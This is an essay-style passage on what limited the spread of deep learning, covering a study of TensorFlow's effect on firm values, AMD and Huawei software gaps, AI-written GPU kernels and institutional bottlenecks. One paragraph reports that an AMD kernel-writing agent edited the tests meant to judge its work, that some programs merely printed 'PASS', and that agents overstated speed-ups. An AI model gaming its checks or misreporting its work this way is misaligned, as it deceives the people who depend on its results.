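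Another problem with the LinkedIn figures is that some of the increase must come from engineers listing a new name for skills they already had. The list of AI skills in an earlier presentation, Rock (2021), *Engineering Value*, includes TensorFlow itself, along with Keras and PyTorch. An engineer who had used Theano for years could therefore add "TensorFlow" in 2016 and appear to have gained a new AI skill.

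The measures also describe late adopters. The ImageNet entries show that researchers had largely switched to deep learning before TensorFlow existed, but companies had not. At TensorFlow's release, three years after AlexNet, only 60 of the public companies in Rock's data had employees who listed deep-learning skills, and 605 had employees with any AI skills. Any large effect TensorFlow had was probably on businesses.

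### TensorFlow and the value of companies

Rock tried to measure that effect by asking whether, after Google gave away software at the heart of its business, investors put a higher value on companies that already had AI skills. The release surprised most observers, so other companies could not have planned for it. Rock therefore treated it as a natural experiment, an outside event that affects some companies more than others.

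The underlying model starts with workers who must decide whether to learn deep learning. Learning costs less for more able people. If θ is a worker's ability, the cost is k/θ, where k measures how hard the subject is. (Rock sets k to 1.) Wages are w₁ with the skill and w₀ without it, so learning pays if w₁ − w₀ is greater than k/θ. The lowest ability at which it pays is

θ* = k / (w₁ − w₀)

Suppose the skill raises wages by $20,000 and k is $40,000. Then θ* is 2, and only workers with ability above 2 will learn the skill. If an easier tool halves k, θ* falls to 1 and more people learn it. Their arrival may reduce the wage gain to, say, $16,000, which raises the threshold to 1.25. That is still below 2, so the supply of skilled workers grows.

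Companies that have already paid for databases and AI projects benefit from this, because the people who run those projects will cost less in future. A company without such projects would have to build them first. The model therefore predicts that the release will raise the market value of companies with AI projects relative to the others. Since the projects are hard to observe, Rock uses employees' AI skills as a proxy for them.

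To test this, Rock combined more than 180 million job records and 52 million skill records from LinkedIn with the accounts of public companies, and followed the companies quarter by quarter from 2014 to 2017. Google is left out. The main equation, slightly simplified, is

market value = β₁ · assets + β₂ · education + β₃ · AI + β₄ · (AI × after) + other skills + company effect + quarter effect

Here AI is the logarithm of the number of AI skills that a company's employees list, and "after" is 1 from TensorFlow's release onward and 0 before. The company effect removes permanent differences between companies, and the quarter effect removes changes common to all of them. β₄ is then the extra value associated with AI skills after the release.

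The headline estimate is about $11 million of market value for every 1% more AI skills. Other versions of the comparison give very different figures:

| Comparison | Extra market value after the release |
|---|---|
| 1% more AI skills, allowing for a wide range of other skills | $11.2 million |
| The same, also allowing for the company's value in the previous quarter | $7.2 million |
| 1% more AI skills, leaving out the fifth of companies with the most | $3.1 to $3.3 million |
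| Any AI skills against none | $1.6 billion per company |
| Any deep-learning skills against none | $14.3 billion per company |

The estimates vary partly because the first three rows give the value of slightly more skill, while the last two give the whole difference between having some and having none. For those two, Rock weighted the companies without AI skills so that, as a group, their market value had moved like that of the companies with AI skills before the release. Allowing for a company's earlier value removes some of the effect of a rising share price but tends to make the estimate too low. The third row shows that the companies with the most AI skills account for much of the effect.

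The direction of the effect is more believable than its size. The margin of error on the $11.2 million figure runs from about $3 million to $20 million. The 2021 presentation reported an effect of about $33 million, or nearly $10 million without the top fifth of companies, and found that companies with middling AI skills gained most. By 2022 the largest and most lasting gains had moved to the companies with the most AI skills. This matters because a tool that mainly helps the leaders does less to spread deep learning than one that helps other companies catch up.

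The total for the last row also calls for caution. Sixty companies at $14.3 billion each makes about $860 billion, which seems far too much for the release of one free software package when several others already existed. The sixty presumably include some of the largest technology companies, whose shares had many reasons to rise in 2016 and 2017. Rock measures value in dollars, so a boom in technology shares adds most to the biggest companies, and the comparison may not remove all of that effect.

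Rock checked whether other skills also became more valuable when TensorFlow came out. Data science, management, advertising and linear regression show no clear jump, while deep learning does. This makes a general technology boom a less likely explanation, although Rock accepts that the jump for deep learning could be noise. The data are also quarterly, and Rock concedes that something else may have made AI skills easier to acquire in late 2015.

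Companies did not become measurably more productive. Between 2014 and 2017, those with more AI skills did not have reliably higher revenue or value added than companies with similar assets and workforces. Rock cites studies by Babina and colleagues and by Acemoglu and colleagues that also found little connection between AI staff and productivity. The rise in market value therefore reflects what investors expected, and they may have been wrong about how much TensorFlow would help or how soon. Slow results are also normal for a new technology, since companies can take decades to reorganise their work around it.

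The study gives moderate support to the view that software spread deep learning in business from late 2015. Rock argues that cloud computing, which lets companies rent machines, had already eased the shortage of computing power, while skilled people remained scarce and the best AI researchers could earn more than $1 million a year. This is consistent with a lack of skills being the main limit for many companies. But the release came three years after AlexNet, when Theano, Torch and Caffe were already free, so the study estimates the effect of adding one more framework and cannot show what would have happened without any. It also doesn't show how much the same companies would have gained from cheaper GPUs. Measuring that would take a similar comparison between companies or researchers who gained access to GPUs and others who did not.

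## What later shortages show, from rival chips to AI-written code

Some later shortages make it easier to separate the effects of chips and software than the years around AlexNet do, because one was plentiful while the other was scarce. Nvidia's rivals have had fast chips but poor software, and many university researchers have had few chips on which to run excellent free software. AI models have also started to write the low-level code that made it expensive to leave Nvidia.

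### Software that fits one kind of chip

By the late 2010s, frameworks made standard networks easy to train on Nvidia's GPUs, but unusual ones were often slow. Barham and Isard of Google explained why in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* (2019). GPUs and similar chips work best with large kernels that specialists have tuned for one operation. Frameworks therefore offer a limited set of such operations, and a researcher whose idea needs something else gets a slow program. Barham and Isard complained that their colleagues kept speeding up five-year-old benchmarks while making new ideas harder to explore.

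*Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut* gives the example of a batch of colour photographs, stored as an array with four dimensions (image, row, column and colour) that programmers have to refer to by number. Names would be easier to read and would prevent mistakes, but programs that depart from the usual style run so much more slowly that few researchers try writing them. An idea can therefore lose the hardware lottery because of the kernels as well as the chips.

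Moving ordinary code to another company's chip was harder still. In *The Grand Illusion* (2023), Mince and colleagues ran functions from three frameworks on Nvidia GPUs and on tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's chips for neural networks. A framework could lose more than 40% of its key functions in the move, and some that still worked became too slow to use. PyTorch on TPUs did worst, while JAX, a Google framework, lost very little.

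Software was therefore the limiting factor in TPU use for a university group with PyTorch code, but not for Google's own staff. The group could still do deep learning by staying with Nvidia and paying its prices. Weak software for rival chips mostly makes computing more expensive, and it stops people only if they can't get or afford the chip their software runs well on.

Companies with enough engineers have since overcome this obstacle. Anthropic, which develops Claude, buys both chips and cloud services from Google, according to the Chinese financial journalist 李 in *一周末打通AMD全套适配*.

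### AMD's GPUs

AMD provides a clearer test than Google because its chips have very similar specifications to Nvidia's. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) compares two GPUs of the same generation that Meta uses in its data centres.

| | AMD MI350X | Nvidia B200 |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, trillion FLOP/s | 2,300 | 2,250 |
| Memory | 288 GB | 180 GB |
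| Top memory speed | 8 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Link to other GPUs in the server | 538 GB/s | 900 GB/s |
| Threads that run in step | 64 | 32 |
| Power limit at Meta | 1,000 W | 750 W |

ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, includes tools that translate CUDA code into HIP, a very similar language for AMD's chips. The translated program usually runs, but it may be slow. For example, if a CUDA routine divides its work into groups of 32 threads to suit Nvidia's chips, an AMD chip that runs 64 threads in step leaves half its thread slots empty. Programmers have to find and redesign every routine that depends on the number 32.

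Meta did this work for the networks that choose what its users see. After tuning, AMD's MI350X trained a representative set of them at 101% of the speed of Nvidia's B200 on average. The full set of changes made training up to 1.5 times as fast as a direct translation of the Nvidia version, so a company that stopped at translation could lose up to a third of the speed. Some of the gain came from changing the networks to use AMD's extra memory, for instance by processing more examples at once.

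The 101% figure slightly overstates AMD's relative performance, because Meta limited the B200 to 750 watts so that air could cool it, while Nvidia's standard version runs at 1,000. Per watt of permitted power, the AMD chip did about a quarter less work. The comparison also had more than 50 authors from Meta and AMD, and few other customers could assign that many people to the job.

The best evidence that software was holding AMD's chips back comes from inference (running finished language models), where speed rose sharply on the same hardware. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Kimi K2.5 Inference* describes a single correction to vLLM, an open-source program for serving language models, that raised the speed for each user from 6.6 to 78.9 tokens (words or parts of words) a second at the same load. In SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference*, new kernels and a better division of the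 model among GPUs raised peak output per GPU from 1,300 to 6,400 tokens a second in three months. SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* reports the largest gain, 110.5-fold in 26 days.

A 110-fold gain also means that the chip started at less than 1% of its later speed, so an AMD card was of little use to anyone who wanted to run DeepSeek's new model right away. SemiAnalysis reports that AMD's chip took 14 weeks after the launch of another model, GLM-5, to become cheaper to run than Nvidia's on a single server in most settings. New models appear every few months, so that delay uses up much of a model's useful life. Such delays occur partly because new techniques often come with a kernel tuned only for the latest Nvidia hardware, according to Hugging Face's *Creating custom kernels for the AMD MI300*, which describes joint work with AMD.

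Some failures on AMD systems produced wrong answers, which is worse than running slowly. *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?* (Shan, Nishball and Xie, 2026) describes a way of spreading the DeepSeek-R1 model over several AMD servers that scored close to zero on school maths problems before March 2026. One option for sharing out the work caused the failure, and without it the system scored above 95%. AMD fixed that fault, but in July the system still scored about 80% instead of 94% with another setting, though only when it handled 64 requests at once. A customer could easily miss an error like that, because the answers still read well.

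Shan and colleagues think the software gap between AMD and Nvidia has moved from single servers, where AMD now does well, to multi-server setups. Large providers split each model across many servers, and the techniques for this often work separately but fail when combined. Free software for Nvidia's chips has supported two of the main techniques in combination since early 2024, while the first public instructions for doing the same on AMD appeared in January 2026. The delay has been shorter for newer models. AMD had a competitive multi-server setup for one of them, MiniMax M3, almost from its release.

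Customers have responded by buying AMD's GPUs. Meta uses hundreds of thousands of them for inference and has trained models on tens of thousands. Microsoft bought the MI300X, skipped the next two models and has announced that it will buy the MI455X. James (2026) reports in *AMD to supply Anthropic with 2 gigawatts of Instinct MI450 GPUs* that Anthropic has ordered 2 gigawatts of AMD GPUs, with the first gigawatt due in the first half of 2027.

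Software was probably the main limit on AMD's sales of AI chips until about 2025, but sales figures alone can't prove it. Shan and colleagues say Microsoft left AMD partly because the chips' memory was unreliable. AMD has also made its GPUs very cheap for favoured customers. OpenAI and Meta can earn AMD shares worth slightly more than the purchase price if they buy enough GPUs and AMD's share price reaches $600, and AMD will invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. These companies might have accepted worse software at such prices. The evidence that software limited the chips' speed is much stronger, because output rose on the same chip.

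AMD has also changed its hardware to suit the way programmers already write GPU code. Its next design, used in the MI455X, runs 32 threads in step, as Nvidia's chips do. This should make it easier to translate Nvidia code in future, but AMD's own kernels for the older design now need rewriting and testing.

### When chips are the scarce input

University researchers tend to have the opposite problem, a shortage of GPUs. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 of them for *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) and found that they typically had one to eight GPUs for days or weeks at a time. The survey was small, but the paper also measured what such a group could train. Pythia-1B, a billion-parameter language model, originally took 64 GPUs three days, or 192 GPU-days. With better settings, four GPUs could train it in 18 days, or 72 GPU-days.

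Better use of software therefore saved more than half the computing and made a model of this size feasible for an ordinary laboratory. It can't do the same for the largest models. Pythia-1B took about 1.8 × 10²¹ FLOP, while the largest training run in Epoch AI's records took about 5 × 10²⁶. At the same efficiency, four GPUs would need nearly 14,000 years for that run. Chips are clearly the limit for academics who want to train such models, but a researcher who adapts a published model or studies a small one may be limited by something else.

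Governments can also create a shortage. The United States began restricting exports of the most advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has changed the rules several times since. Chinese developers already had PyTorch and years of experience with CUDA, so in the short run the controls limited their access to chips but not to software.

DeepSeek's results suggest that this shortage slowed the leading Chinese developers less than one might expect. In the company's own comparison with the leading American models of spring 2026, reproduced by SemiAnalysis, DeepSeek-V4-Pro roughly tied with Claude Opus 4.6 on a test of fixing real software faults (80.6% against 80.8%) and trailed GPT-5.4 on a test of command-line work (67.9% against 75.1%). Nobody knows how good DeepSeek's models would have been with unlimited chips. Serving a model to millions of people also takes chips every day, not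 just during training, and test scores are little help in estimating that cost.

The controls gave Chinese companies a reason to use Huawei's Ascend chips, whose counterpart to CUDA is called CANN. For them, a shortage of chips turned partly into a shortage of software, because code written for Nvidia doesn't run on Ascend. *AscendCraft* (2026) shows the difficulty from an unusual angle, by asking language models to write Ascend kernels. When the models wrote in AscendC, Huawei's language for kernels, the code often failed to compile or gave wrong answers. The remedy has two stages:

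1. The model writes the kernel in a small language that covers the main decisions, such as how to divide up the data, and leaves out most of the chip's details.
2. A series of separate steps translates the result into AscendC, adding those details.

This raised the share of kernels that compiled and gave correct answers. Many also ran at least as fast as PyTorch's default mode, which executes operations one by one. CUDAMat and Theano had helped human programmers in much the same way, by letting them use a simpler language instead of programming the chip directly.

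*CANN Bench* (2026), a test for AI-written Ascend kernels, cites at least four projects that use language models to write or tune them. This effort suggests that Ascend kernels are still scarce. It is less certain that software is the main constraint on Huawei's users, because they are also short of chips.

### Kernels and ports written by AI

Skilled kernel programmers took years to train, and Nvidia's customers had accumulated far more of the kernels they wrote than AMD's or Huawei's customers. If AI can now write kernels cheaply, much of Nvidia's software advantage should disappear.

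*AMDKernelVault* (2026) tested how well models translate PyTorch operations into HIP kernels, and the results were modest. GPT-5's code compiled 75.5% of the time but was correct only 24.0% of the time. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, was correct 34.0% of the time after training on examples of AMD kernels. On the easier job of improving HIP kernels that already worked, GPT-5's versions were correct 87% of the time and the trained Qwen model's 84%, compared with 18% for Qwen before training. General models had probably seen too little AMD code, so a lack of training data partly explains the software shortage.

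The hardest kernels failed because of familiar problems such as badly chosen tile sizes, threads that didn't wait for one another and scattered memory reads. Raina's group had to manage scattered reads by hand in 2009. But GPT-5 was about a year old when these results appeared, and newer models working as agents can compile a program, run it on the chip, read the error messages and try again.

Anthropic executive Tom Brown told an AMD conference in July 2026 that one engineer had set Claude to work on a rack of AMD chips and left it running over a weekend. On Monday the engineer had a chart showing Anthropic's leading model getting steadily faster on the chips, which Brown had expected to take a big project.

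In November, Anthropic gave investors figures for what was probably the same job. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*, reports that it took around three days instead of up to 12 months. Claude wrote or translated nearly all the kernels. 快科技's *NVIDIA护城河被挖！AI自己适配AMD显卡* (2026) adds that moving to a new kind of chip usually occupies dozens of engineers for months. It also reports that, according to the small print, the port was for one model and covered only prompt processing, the stage in which a model reads the user's text before it starts to answer. Training and the rest of inference were not included. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, which gave it a reason to present the result favourably, and its comparison figure of 6 to 12 months came from earlier projects, not from a team doing the same job by hand. Even so, a large reduction is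 credible, because Meta and SemiAnalysis describe similar experiences.

At Meta, agents repair translated CUDA code until it compiles, and when AMD has no equivalent of a rarely used CUDA library, they write a substitute. The agents also made individual kernels 1.6 to 2 times as fast. At SemiAnalysis, a team of only two or three engineers worked on getting new models to run on each chip. With agents, they found and fixed faults in vLLM and similar programs, which Shan and colleagues say would have been impossible three to six months earlier.

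Checking AI-written kernels takes a surprising amount of the effort. AMD's kernel-writing agent could edit the tests meant to judge its work, so its developers added a mode that undoes such edits. Another AMD tool looks for programs that simply print "PASS". An agent can also claim to have improved a kernel when it has only called one of AMD's existing tuned routines. A reported speed-up therefore means little until someone has independently checked the kernel's answers and timing. One of AMD's verified gains was 21.8% for a whole system, which is useful but far smaller than the gains from fixing badly broken software.

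Ordinary programs show how far this could go. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Jarred Sumner's team moved Bun, a 535,000-line tool for running JavaScript, from the language Zig to Rust in 11 days. Anthropic owns Bun, and Sumner used a pre-release Claude model for much of the work, so the account comes from an interested party. But Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files inside Anthropic's coding tool and concluded that the new Bun was running on millions of devices. Willison also quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto, who said that programming languages "used to be LOCK IN" and increasingly aren't.

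CUDA code is harder to move than Bun was. In both cases, the new code's answers can be checked against the old program's. But a kernel must also be fast, and the agent can measure its speed only by running it on the chip it is meant for. Bun ran on the same kinds of processor before and after the move, so Sumner's team didn't have to redesign its calculations for different hardware.

Cheaper porting matters most to medium-sized customers. Moving a program to a rival chip saves money overall only if the saving per chip, multiplied by the number of chips, exceeds the cost of the port. In an invented example, 30 engineers at $20,000 a month each for nine months cost $5.4 million. If the rival chip is $3,000 cheaper, a company must buy more than 1,800 chips to save money overall. Meta could justify a port at that cost, but a hospital or a small company could not. If AI cuts the cost to $90,000,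 the threshold falls to 30 chips.

Nvidia's software advantage seems to be shrinking, especially for large buyers that run language models. AMD's Andrew Dieckman told reporters in July that customers hardly mention CUDA any more, because they work with programs that hide it and agents now tune models for AMD's chips. 快科技's *NVIDIA最深的护城河要凉！AMD放言：CUDA已不值一提* (2026) notes that AMD has an obvious interest in saying so, and that many companies will prefer proven equipment when a data centre costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The advantage remains large where several techniques must work together across many servers, and probably also for small groups that have no one to investigate a wrong answer.

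AI-written code also turns part of the software shortage back into a hardware shortage, because an agent that tunes kernels needs a GPU to test them on. Shan and colleagues report that AMD's engineers mostly complain about a lack of stable GPU clusters, and that agents have made the problem worse. An engineer who once needed a couple of servers can now run dozens of agents at once, each of which needs GPUs. The shortage now holds back software that would help AMD sell its chips. AMD planned to give its developers 8,000 more GPUs during 2026, but Shan and colleagues expected them to still have less than a tenth as many as Nvidia's developers.

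### Using AI without a GPU or a framework

Most people who use AI today have never installed PyTorch. They use a web page or an app to type into a hosted model, which runs in its owner's data centre. Using a pretrained network such as DeCAF still required some programming in 2013, but people can instruct a hosted language model in plain English. Neither chips nor frameworks directly limit these users, so how quickly they put AI to use must depend on something else.

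Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that people and organisations now set the pace. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but to transform society only as fast as institutions can change. Their example is medicine, where AI may speed up drug discovery, but new drugs still have to go through clinical trials, which take years because of safety risks and regulation. Better models or more GPUs would produce more candidate drugs without shortening the trials. Kapoor and colleagues want researchers to ask which parts of the trials regulators could safely make faster.

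Narayanan and Kapoor had made the longer argument in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. One of their examples is a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it partly detected what doctors already knew. The hospitals had the software and the computers to run it but lacked a reliable way to find out whether it helped their patients, and developing one takes time even with faster chips.

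Kapoor and colleagues also doubt that AI will soon remove these obstacles on its own. They see rapid progress on tasks whose results are easy to check and much less on open-ended ones. In their first experiments, expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers produced by AI agents. That result supports their view of open-ended research, but it doesn't show how much an ordinary company could gain from tasks that AI already does well. They were launching an organisation to study these bottlenecks.

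Hosted models still need GPUs, which supports the case for compute. The provider now buys the chips instead of the user, and has to ration use or raise prices when it runs short. Anthropic's contracts suggest that it expects to need far more GPUs. Besides the 2 gigawatts from AMD, 李 lists an agreement with SpaceX worth nearly $45 billion, made when Anthropic's annualized revenue was $47 billion. Anthropic probably wouldn't commit this much if it thought customers' slow adoption was its main problem.

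People have also given models more work. Shan and colleagues recorded their own staff's use of coding agents for about three months. The median request contained 140,000 tokens of input, compared with 8,000 in the standard test they had used before. Most of this input repeated earlier input, and a server with unlimited storage could reuse earlier computation for 99.2% of the input tokens. But storing the results takes a great deal of GPU memory, and one person can run many agents at once.

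More compute might even loosen the organisational limits. A company has to redesign its work around a model that makes frequent mistakes, but it could hand whole tasks to a much better model with fewer changes. So far, better models have generally taken more computing to train. Kapoor and colleagues call the extreme form of this view technological determinism. A milder form seems reasonable for software companies, where an agent can test its own work without a clinical trial.

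Doubling everyone's usage limits at no charge could help settle the disagreement. Programmers with dozens of agents would probably use most of the extra capacity within days, so compute is what limits them. A hospital that hasn't decided whether a doctor or a manager should be responsible for a model's advice would use hardly any of the extra capacity. Nobody seems to have run this experiment across different kinds of organisation. Anthropic's spending is weaker evidence than it looks because it reflects the sales the company expects, and such expectations can be wrong. Nvidia's investors misjudged demand for CUDA in 2008.

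A provider or a government can also withdraw hosted access. Gergely reports in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that the model Sumner used to rewrite Bun was unavailable for a time because of US export controls. Someone who had a gaming card and a copy of Caffe in 2014 could keep using both, whatever their makers or a government later decided.
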